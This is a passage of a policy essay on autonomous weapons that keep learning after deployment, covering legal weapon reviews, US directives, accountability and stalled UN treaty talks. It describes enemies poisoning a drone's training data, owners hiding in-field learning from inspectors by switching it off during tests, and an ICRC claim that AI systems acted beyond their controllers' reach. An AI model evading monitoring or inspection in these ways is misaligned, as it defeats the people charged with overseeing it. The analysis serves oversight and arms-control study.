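That is nearly enough for a rifle, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that decision, so many legal scholars want its reviewers to also check whether it can follow the rules on choosing targets. The standard it should meet is unclear. One international tribunal has referred to a "reasonable belief" that the target is lawful, and at least two states tell their forces to have "reasonable certainty". An engineer can't tell from either phrase whether a tank score of 0.9 is high enough.

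Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviewers must also consider human rights law, environmental law and any other law that binds the state. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed over rough ground in the rain. Reviewers could approve it with conditions, rather than simply accept or reject it, and commanders would get a checklist. This works well for a frozen model, but if the vehicle keeps learning, the conditions under which it becomes unreliable may change after commanders receive the checklist.

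A good test record can also mislead legal reviewers. Developers often can't explain why a neural network gets its answers right, and Buchan warns that without an explanation, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers might allow it only for defence, in stable surroundings or under direct human control, and they might have to reject it if such conditions would not be enough.

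Many states may not review new weapons at all. More than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct such reviews. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders have little idea how strict they are.

### Approving what the weapon might become

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so a changed weapon needs another review only if it counts as new. Buchan argues that the change must be material. Software built to defend a state's own computer networks needs another review if someone modifies it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone that has only become smaller and lighter does not. Buchan therefore rejects the view, supported by Australia's official guide, that reviews of autonomous weapons should continue throughout their service.

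Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, advises weapons developers that a system can become legally new if an update changes how it selects targets, or if the old version is used in a new environment. How much change is needed remains unsettled. The chambers expects the single review at the end of development to be replaced by a series of checks, as frequent as the software updates.

Gates suit gated updates, because somebody has the new version in hand and can show it to a lawyer. In-field learning takes effect first. The legal scholars who distinguish optimising from modifying would still permit reviews after deployment, but only on a strict condition. They read Article 36 as preventive, so each review has to cover what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next one. In symbols:

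$$B_t \cup R(t,\Delta) \subseteq L$$

Here $B_t$ is the set of things the weapon does when reviewed, $R(t,\Delta)$ is the set of things it could plausibly learn to do in the interval $\Delta$ before the next review, and $L$ is the set of lawful behaviours. An army can shrink $R$ by reviewing the weapon more often or limiting its learning more tightly.

Suppose the drone that attacks any vehicle with a tank score above 0.9 can lower that threshold by at most 0.02 a day and can change nothing else. If tests find no civilian vehicle scoring above 0.7, reviewers could approve ten days of learning at once, because the threshold can't fall below 0.7 in that time. But tanks covered with tyres score 0.6, as do some tractors, so the approved drone would still ignore those tanks.

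It could do better by learning to look for gun barrels, but that would change the scores themselves. Reviewers would have to know how far any tractor's score might rise after ten days of learning from pictures nobody has seen yet, which is much harder to bound than a threshold. The scholars accept that predicting everything a weapon might learn may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. A drone that learns only how to correct for wind could probably meet their condition. I expect very few target-recognition designs to meet it while still learning anything useful about disguises.

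Other lawyers and engineers propose "runtime verification" instead. A state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, accept that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, monitor it constantly and correct it when it goes wrong. This is more practical, but it needs people to do the monitoring, and they may discover a violation only after the weapon has hit something like a civilian bus. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

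The number of drones is a further difficulty. If 1,000 drones each learn separately and each needs a weekly review, a team that can examine five a day, seven days a week, would review only 35, so the army would need 29 teams. All of them would need access to drones that are in use in combat. Researchers are working on weapons that would report their own changes and flag when a new review might be due. That would cut the workload, but if a drone has recorded ten civilian trucks as military vehicles, its records would show nothing unusual, and it would not flag the mistake.

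William Boothby's rule that a weapon may learn more restraint but may not loosen legal limits settles only the easy cases. When the drone starts attacking vehicles covered with tyres, it has loosened no legal limit as long as they are all tanks, but if some are tractors it has made a terrible mistake. Its targeting has broadened either way, so reviewers need to know what else it would now attack.

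### What the American rules require

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, "any further changes to the system" after a weapon's first operational tests "will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and testing and evaluation). Testers must look for new operating states, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester can order extra tests of each one. The rule doesn't exempt changes that a weapon makes to itself. But the directive doesn't specify that the tests must come before the changed weapon attacks anything, perhaps because its drafters were thinking of changes made by engineers.

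The directive is more compatible with gated updates. Testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and officials must verify before fielding that this reprogramming would be fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A modified version must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Whether a change needs another review therefore depends heavily on how the first approval was worded. If the officials approved a drone for use against tanks under improvised disguises, retraining it on tyres may need no further senior review, but it may need both rounds if they approved the drone only for tanks in plain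 view. In an urgent case the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

Autonomy triggers the senior review, whether or not the weapon learns. A drone that retrains its recognition model every few minutes but attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and skips the review. A drone that picks its own targets usually needs the review, even if it never learns. In July 2026, Just Security, a law and policy forum, published an argument that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. A definition of in-field learning would be a useful addition.

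In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required it to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Washington Post.

The memorandum supports arguments both for and against learning weapons. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that people can monitor and correct. It orders safeguards so that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That clause seems aimed mainly at software suppliers, but an enemy who poisons a learning weapon's data is also modifying it without the government's approval. A weapon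 that anyone can teach by arranging decoys in a field is therefore hard to reconcile with the clause.

### Speeding up the lawyers

Army rules already cover soldiers who alter their equipment. If they substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds, and one office at headquarters has to write another. McKee and Colclough call this reliance on one office a single point of failure and suggest three remedies. Lawyers in fighting units could write the first review and send it up for final approval. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. A streamlined board could fast-track critical cases, with AI helping to sort the queue.

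The table applies the current rules and these proposals to the tank-hunting drone. The Army has not ruled on any of these cases, so the entries are a plausible reading.

| Change | Current Army rules | With the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The drone corrects for a worn motor within tested limits | The existing approval probably stands | No difference |
| Engineers retrain it to recognise tanks covered with tyres | Headquarters reviews it if the change is substantial | Lawyers in the theatre could clear it |
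| The drone learns to recognise those tanks in flight | Nobody submits the change before it takes effect | No difference, unless the first review covered such learning |
| The drone starts attacking fuel trucks | The original approval probably no longer holds | A new review, perhaps a faster one |

The proposals shorten the wait between someone proposing a change and a lawyer approving it. They do little for in-field learning, where nobody proposes a change, but they could help a lot with gated updates if the Army defines "substantial" sensibly. McKee and Colclough leave open when retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics should require a new review. If it never did, a retrained model that had begun to attack tractors could reach the front without a lawyer seeing it. A better test would be to compare the two versions and have a lawyer review the new one if it attacks kinds of vehicle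 that the old one did not.

Buchan doubts that reviews near the front can handle complex AI. The law lets a battlefield commander carry out a review with a legal adviser's help, but they may lack the technical knowledge or access to people who have it. Checking a weapon against every branch of international law may take a team of specialists away from the front. McKee and Colclough's second proposal partly addresses this problem, because specialists would settle the hard questions about the basic system in advance and leave narrower ones to reviewers in the theatre.

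The Pentagon has begun to fast-track legal reviews in one area, weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under Hegseth's September memorandum, lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Even this quick review would be slow for a war like Ukraine's. In the earlier model of update delays, adding 10 days of legal work to a one-day update lowers the average hit probability from 0.67 to 0.39 against an enemy who changes tactics every two weeks. An army that wants updates within hours would have to finish most of the legal work before the enemy changes tactics.

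The memorandum also tells officials to reuse earlier clearances and, where tests point to low or manageable risk, to issue interim or time-limited approvals, ExecutiveGov reports. Reuse makes sense when two units have the same system in the same configuration, which is no longer true of two drones that have learned in different valleys. A time-limited approval suits a learning weapon better because it can expire before the weapon's behavior has changed much.

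### How civilian regulators handle changing software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a similar problem in medical software, such as programs that read scans. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan can include automatic updates, and it should state whether every device will change the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients.

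This is close to what the legal scholars want for weapons, because the regulator approves a set of possible changes in advance. An army could write a similar plan for the drone. The plan might allow the model to learn to recognize tanks in new disguises, but require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests on civilian vehicles. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in service.

If engineers ran those tests at base, the plan would amount to a gated update with the paperwork done in advance, which is probably its best use. If the drone had to run them itself behind enemy lines, it could test only on the pictures it carried, which might not include the local tractors. No plan can stop an enemy from changing its appearance in response to new software, a problem hospitals don't have with tumours.

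European aviation guidance has been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, but not systems that keep learning in operation. An aircraft maker can still improve a model, but it has to submit the result as a new version for the regulator to assess. NASA's F-15 did learn in the air, but only as a research aircraft.

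An armed drone's surroundings change, as a hospital's patients do, and its mistakes can kill bystanders who never agreed to the risk, as an airliner's can. The medical approach is more useful to an army because it allows planned change, but it works only if someone can check the results.

### Who answers for the civilian vehicle?

In Areej's example, a learning weapon misidentifies a civilian vehicle. Suppose the weapon is a drone, the vehicle is a tractor, and the farmer dies. The operator sent the drone to a valley and never saw the tractor. The engineers' learning rule ran as designed. The reviewers approved a version that would have ignored the tractor, and the commander relied on their approval. The drone cannot be put on trial, and each of these people can truthfully say that they did not choose this target or know that the drone would choose it.

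Critics call this an accountability gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is unfair to hold people responsible for any learning machine whose behaviour they cannot in principle predict.

The usual reply is that people chose to field the weapon and remain answerable for that choice. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including launching a drone. The state may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. If a commander knows that a weapon changes how it identifies tanks and still sends it over farmland, unpredictability is a poor excuse when it hits a tractor, because that unpredictability was a reason not to use the weapon.

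Official policies also hold people responsible. The American directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" and Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight". A US Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further and write into law that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

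This reply is convincing about who ought to answer but weaker on whether any individual will. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who carelessly risked the farmer's life might lose a promotion but escape conviction. This gap already exists, since the same can happen when an artillery officer misreads a map. Learning weapons would widen it because more people could honestly say they did not know what the weapon would do.

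They also make it harder to establish what went wrong. Perhaps the drone left the factory unable to tell that kind of tractor from a tank, in which case the developers and reviewers may be responsible. Perhaps it learned the mistake on Tuesday from strikes nobody had checked, and whoever let it train on them is at fault. Or the commander may have used it somewhere the approval did not cover. If the explosion destroyed the drone's weights and nobody kept a copy, investigators may never find out which of these happened.

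Good records would close part of the gap. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Pump Court Chambers advises developers to keep change logs that show a state exactly what changed between releases. It also warns that courts in several countries have been willing to question companies, and the people who run them, about what they supplied. A drone that learns in flight would have to transmit its log before it explodes, and jamming may prevent that.

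MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's September rule on AI-assisted programming also keeps developers fully accountable for code that AI writes or modifies. If an army applied the same rule to what a weapon learns, a named person would answer for each change to its targeting, but only because that person had approved the change first.

Accountability can also push officers towards taking risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the counter-drone memorandum, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. That is reasonable when drones are flying over a base and its defences are delayed. If the Pentagon extended the practice to learning weapons, officers would have to explain in writing why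 they held back a doubtful update. It would then be sensible to require the same signed explanation from officers who let a weapon keep learning.

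## Will states agree to limit weapons that learn?

A national rule on learning binds only that country's army, and officers who expect the enemy's drones to learn will press for exceptions. States are seeking common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 but have not agreed on any limit on learning. A December 2025 draft contained one, but negotiators seem to have removed it in the last hours of talks in September 2026. In November the parties gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, which may not be legally binding.

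### What the main parties want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* reports that Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, told the Guardian that the aim is to set limits, not to ban every autonomous weapon.

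How far an agreement would limit weapons that learn depends largely on which functions it requires to be predictable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last round of talks, the ICRC asked negotiators to keep a requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. A drone that learns to fly in a crosswind could meet this requirement because none of those functions changes, but one that changes how it recognises tanks probably could not. The ICRC already regards learning after activation as a source of unpredictability, so its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover most in-field learning of target recognition even if the treaty never mentioned learning.

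The ICRC also proposed a ban on weapons that can be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A drone that complies with this ban when it is approved could stop complying as it learns. For instance, if tank crews tend to stand near their camouflaged vehicles, the drone might learn that a small group of people is a good sign of a tank.

Russia opposes any new law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report that bdnews24 (2026) carried in March.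 Türkiye opposes a binding instrument too, and stated in a United Nations transcript that references to control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Britain and the United States disagree about how far existing international humanitarian law (IHL) goes. In talks in March 2025, the Americans argued that IHL does not itself require human control. The British accepted this but replied that nobody can be sure of complying with IHL without such control, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Under the American view, a state might defend a learning weapon by showing that it hits only lawful targets. The British would also require that someone be able to make an informed judgement about using the weapon and control its effects, which is hard if a drone changed how it identifies tanks an hour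 ago.

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW and make up about 55% of its membership, but the CCW does not take decisions by majority vote.

### China's five traits

China has gone further than the other large military powers in proposing to ban a kind of learning. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons. The last is "evolution", meaning that the device learns autonomously from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

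The paper then suggests a treaty against weapons with all five. The tank-hunting drone that has learned to recognise tanks under tyres would probably escape it:

| Characteristic | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since a person chose the valley |
| No way to stop it once it has started | No, if it has an off switch |
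| Killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, since it looks for tanks |
| Learning beyond human expectations | Doubtful, since its designers wanted it to learn disguises |

A manufacturer could exempt almost any weapon from the ban by fitting an off switch. A ban that applies only to indiscriminate weapons would add little, because IHL already forbids them, and it would not cover other weapons, however dangerous they might be.

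In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) made a similar objection to an earlier version of the list, arguing that a ban on weapons with those traits could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising autonomous weapons that lack one of them. In April 2018, on the day China's delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

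The 2022 paper can also be read more broadly. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A drone that has flown into heavy jamming does not meet these conditions, whether or not it learns. If every autonomous weapon is either acceptable or unacceptable, that drone is unacceptable, and the ban would cover many weapons, including some that armies already use. The paper's list of characteristics is also explicitly open-ended.

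The narrow reading fits the text better, because the sentence that proposes a treaty refers to systems with all five characteristics. A weapon with only three or four of them is neither clearly banned nor clearly acceptable. China did ask for more specific criteria for "evolution", and they are badly needed, because a drone can hardly exceed the expectations of a developer who expects it to learn almost anything. A better test would compare what the weapon has learned with a written list of what its reviewers approved.

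### How the clause on machine learning disappeared

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS instead recommended against weapons that significantly modify their own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". This was the only clause that named machine learning, but it was weak because it used "should", unlike the draft's prohibitions, and did not define "significantly".

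Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in a January consultation objected to the second of these. Some also wanted to make legal reviews and testing mandatory, and one delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems altogether.

Other parts of the draft were at least as important for learning weapons. One clause recommended a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets. This was the most relevant clause for a drone that keeps hunting tanks but changes how it recognises them. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in attack as international humanitarian law requires.

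On 3 September 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised version. He replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An engineer still could not tell from the word "material" whether lowering a tank score from 0.9 to 0.8 needs a review, though lawyers may find the term more familiar.

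The clause on mission parameters was apparently still in the text the next afternoon, because Türkiye referred to it as paragraph 36(d) when it stated its own reading. The group adopted its final report that night. The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The following week, France told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked several elements, including limits on a system modifying its own mission parameters and legal reviews for modified systems. France's account is credible because it had just taken part in the negotiations and was not complaining about the result. Austria did complain, saying that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

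IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post report on part of that last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-selected targets before an attack. The account does not mention who wanted the clause on mission parameters removed.

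| Element | Earlier draft that contained it | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control to comply with the law | December 2025 | Kept |
| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | December 2025 | Kept |
| Limits on a system changing its mission parameters | December 2025 | Absent |
| Review of significant modifications | December 2025 | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | December 2025 | Absent |
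| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | July 2026 | Absent |

Losing the review of AI-picked targets may matter as much for learning weapons as losing the clause that named machine learning. If the drone had learned to treat tractors as tanks, a person checking each target before the attack would have had a chance to notice.

Opponents of in-field learning can still use the report to make their case. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report requires the use of a weapon and its anticipated effects in different circumstances to be understandable. It is hard to see how a commander could understand the effects of a weapon that may recognise different targets within a week. Supporters could answer that limits on the weapon's area, operating time and number of attacks keep its effects understandable whatever it learns. The report doesn't settle this, and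 it creates no legal obligations.

It also covers only some of the weapons that learn. Its definition applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, so a drone with an autonomous mode counts even if its pilots rarely use it. But a drone without such a mode is not covered, even if it retrains its recognition model every few minutes, because an operator has to confirm each shot. That operator may be looking at a blurred shape that the software has wrongly labelled as a tank with high confidence. An instrument about autonomy will not address that problem without a separate rule on learning.

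### Two more years

The parties met again in Geneva on 16 November for the treaty's review conference. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted a treaty within a year. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the discussion but thought the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept.

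At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, the negotiators reached a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the text could end up binding, non-binding or a mixture, as Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports.

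Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC added that AI systems had shown during 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

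A limit on learning could return during these two years. France wants experts to discuss the elements that were dropped. The United States opposes a binding treaty, but it listed when and how to review modifications among the questions that needed more time, and it suggested subgroups on particular legal or technical issues. Governments that want to keep their weapons up to date also have reason to want clear rules about which changes need a review. A non-binding text on reviewing changed weapons therefore looks achievable, but a binding ban on in-field learning looks much less likely while every party has a veto.

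States in favour of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the objectors, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. RBC-Ukraine reports Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch as saying that states can agree treaties in as little as 15 months. But South Africa, which supports negotiations, has warned against moving the issue elsewhere because it wants all the states with a stake in it to take part. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China might still make learning weapons less respectable, but it would not directly restrain the armies most able to build them.

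Voluntary declarations have not attracted every state either. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendations were fairly modest, asking governments to assess the risks in more detail and document decisions so that someone remains accountable.

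### Do rivals leave no choice?

States usually refuse limits on the grounds that a rival would gain from them. Kania observes that major militaries hesitate to constrain AI while potential adversaries seek an advantage. The argument has some force, and a simple game shows when it holds.

Two rival armies each decide whether to field weapons that learn. An army that fields them against a rival that abstains gains an advantage worth $b$, and the rival loses the same amount. If both field them, the advantages cancel out. Fielding costs the owner $c$ in accidents. It also makes escalation more likely, for example because a drone attacks something across a border that nobody meant it to attack, and each army that fields the weapons adds a cost $e$ to both sides. If neither army fields them, both score zero. The results for the first army are:

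| | Rival abstains | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| First army abstains | $0$ | $-b-e$ |
| First army fields | $b-c-e$ | $-c-2e$ |

In both columns, fielding the weapons improves the first army's result by $b-c-e$. So it fields them if $b$ is greater than $c+e$, and the rival does the same. Suppose $b$ is 10, $c$ is 3 and $e$ is 4. An army that fields the weapons alone scores 3 and leaves its rival at −14. If both field them, each scores −11 instead of the zero it would get if neither did. An army that then gave up its weapons alone would fall from −11 to −14. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that both sides kept would make both better off.

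If accidents do more harm and $c$ is 7, an army that fields the weapons alone scores −1. Each army would then do better to abstain whatever the other does, so both would hold back without a treaty.

In this version of the game, "they are doing it, so we must" is a poor argument. If learning weapons aren't worth their accidents when the rival abstains, they still aren't when the rival fields them. The argument works better if falling behind does more harm than getting ahead does good, which seems realistic for a country that fears invasion. Suppose that being ahead is worth 6 and being behind is worth −10, with $c$ at 3 and $e$ at 4 as before. An army that fields the weapons alone now scores −1, so it would rather abstain if its rival does. But if the rival fields them, abstaining scores −14 and fielding scores −11. Each army will therefore field the weapons unless it is sure the other will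 abstain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat, so an agreement needs inspections and some penalty for cheating. Where both sides would prefer mutual restraint, reassurance may be enough, and even voluntary exchanges about how each army updates its weapons could help. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at a summit of Pacific states. An understanding between the two leaders could do more to ease an arms race than a text with 128 authors.

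It is easy to overestimate $b$, because a rival that abstains from in-field learning can still use fast gated updates. In the earlier model of update delays, adapting within an hour gained little over updating after a day unless the enemy changed tactics every couple of days. So fear of a rival is often a good reason to speed up gated updates. To justify in-field learning, a government would have to show that the rival's tactics change faster than the government's engineers can respond.

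Governments may also underestimate $c$. If a drone learns to attack tractors, farmers suffer most of the harm, and they may live in a country where the drone's owner doesn't have to worry about their votes or compensation claims. An army that counts only its own losses could field weapons that leave everyone worse off. The enemy can also influence $c$ by supplying misleading examples, so a weapon that seems safe in exercises may become a liability to its owner once an enemy tries to mislead it.

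Kania's account of the Chinese military suggests that its $c$ could be fairly high. Its command culture prioritizes central control, and it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom, so China might hold back from unpredictable weapons regardless of what it signs. But Kania was writing in 2018, and some Chinese military writers have since published enthusiastic articles about weapons that evolve in combat, which rival armies tend to read.

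Some officials already regard close human control as out of date. Ermert quotes Jeroen van der Vlugt, a chief information officer, as saying this about the rule that a person must trigger a weapon. But an army can drop that rule and still use models that don't learn in the field. So far, the race has mostly been for autonomy and faster updates.

### How long could cheating stay hidden?

Rivals usually face each other for years, which makes restraint easier. An army that cheats may gain for a while, but once the other side finds out, both will field the weapons. Suppose that each month counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the month before it, and that cheating stays hidden for $k$ months. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is worthwhile if:

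$$\delta^{k} < \frac{b-c-e}{b+e}$$

With $b$ at 10, $c$ at 3 and $e$ at 4, the right-hand side is 3/14, or about 0.21. If a government gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before, cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for at least 15 months. In a war it could lose within months, the government might give each month only half the weight of the month before, and cheating would then be worthwhile if it could stay hidden for three months. An agreement could therefore hold in peacetime with fairly slow inspections but break down soon after war begins, even if inspections don't slow down.

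A weapon's ability to learn is especially hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count tanks. But two drones with identical hardware can differ only in whether their software is allowed to save what it learns, and someone can change that setting after an inspection.

Watching the drones fly doesn't help much either, because a drone that starts attacking tyre-covered tanks may have received a gated update. Inspectors could show the same drone the same pictures before and after a week of exercises, and a change in its answers would show that its software had changed. But the owner could turn learning off for the week, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests.

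Diplomats have so far proposed mainly voluntary measures. The December 2025 draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and would have required them to investigate incidents internally. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges to build confidence, and in 2022 China had offered case studies, workshops and exchanges of practice. Such exchanges would be useful to states that want reassurance. They can reveal how an army intends to handle changes, but not whether a particular drone has been learning. Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, both of which an inspector would want to see.

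Cryptography could answer part of this objection. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. If one weight in a model changes, the hash changes completely, but nobody can work out the model from the hash. An army could file the hash of each approved model with a neutral body before any drone carried it. Inspectors could later calculate the hash of the model inside a drone and compare the two, without learning how the drone recognises tanks. This would also work with gated updates, since the army would only have to file a new hash before releasing each version.

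If 5% of a large fleet had been learning secretly, checking 60 drones at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the hash would have to cover everything that can affect the choice of targets, including any separate memory in which a drone with a frozen network might store new examples. The inspectors would need to read the memory themselves rather than rely on the drone's computer to report its own hash. Even then, a matching hash would prove only that the drone carries the approved files at that moment, and an owner who had warning of the visit could reload them beforehand.

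A physical lock would be harder to reverse quickly. Engineers could store the recognition model on a chip that the drone cannot rewrite in flight, so every update would require replacing or unlocking the chip at base. Inspectors can examine a chip more easily than a setting. But the drone could still keep a small learned correction in its working memory, and the experiments with drones in wind show that a handful of coefficients can change behaviour considerably. Limiting onboard computing power would not rule this out, because adjusting a few coefficients takes very little computation.

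In wartime, the best evidence may come from wreckage. An army that recovers an unexploded enemy drone could calculate the hash of its model and ask the neutral body whether anyone had filed it. If no one had, the drone's owner would at least face questions. The owner could reply that the finders had tampered with the drone, so a laboratory that both sides trusted would have to examine it. Encryption could stop the laboratory from reading the model, unless the treaty required owners to provide a key after an incident. The deletion of "traceability" from the September report makes such a requirement harder to introduce, because it would have built on that principle.

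States could also regulate the visible effects of these weapons instead of inspecting how they learn. China's paper and others cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol has no inspectors, but soldiers with burned retinas are hard to hide. If a drone learns the wrong lesson and burns a tractor, the wreck doesn't show that learning was the cause, because a drone with frozen software might have hit it too. The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would be easier to check, because the burned tractor would itself point to a violation, whether or not the drone had been learning. The ICRC notes that an earlier draft included such a restriction and that negotiators had removed it by the summer.

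## What evidence would settle the trade-off?

States have extended their talks on autonomous weapons by two years, and in that time an army could find out whether in-field learning is worth having. NASA flew the same F-15 with its learning on and off, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for software that recognises targets. Much of the dispute is about quantities that testers could measure, though no trial can settle the part that is about values.

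### Five measurable questions

| Question | What testers would measure |
|---|---|
| How much does in-field learning add to fast gated updates? | Difference in hit rate, especially in the first days after a new disguise |
| How often does learning produce unlawful or dangerous behaviour? | Attacks on civilians or civilian vehicles per 1,000 encountered |
| How easily can an enemy steer the learning? | Number of decoys, and days of work, needed to plant a chosen mistake |
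| Do the limits hold without a communications link? | Breaches of area, time, target type or attack count under jamming |
| Do failures cluster across a fleet? | How often several drones make the same mistake on the same day |

The answer to the first question depends on how often the enemy changes tactics. In the update-delay model, learning within an hour instead of updating within a day adds about 3 percentage points to the hit rate if the enemy changes tactics every two weeks, and about 19 if the enemy changes them every two days. So people who are trying to win, rather than the testers, should choose how often the disguises change.

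### One drone in three versions

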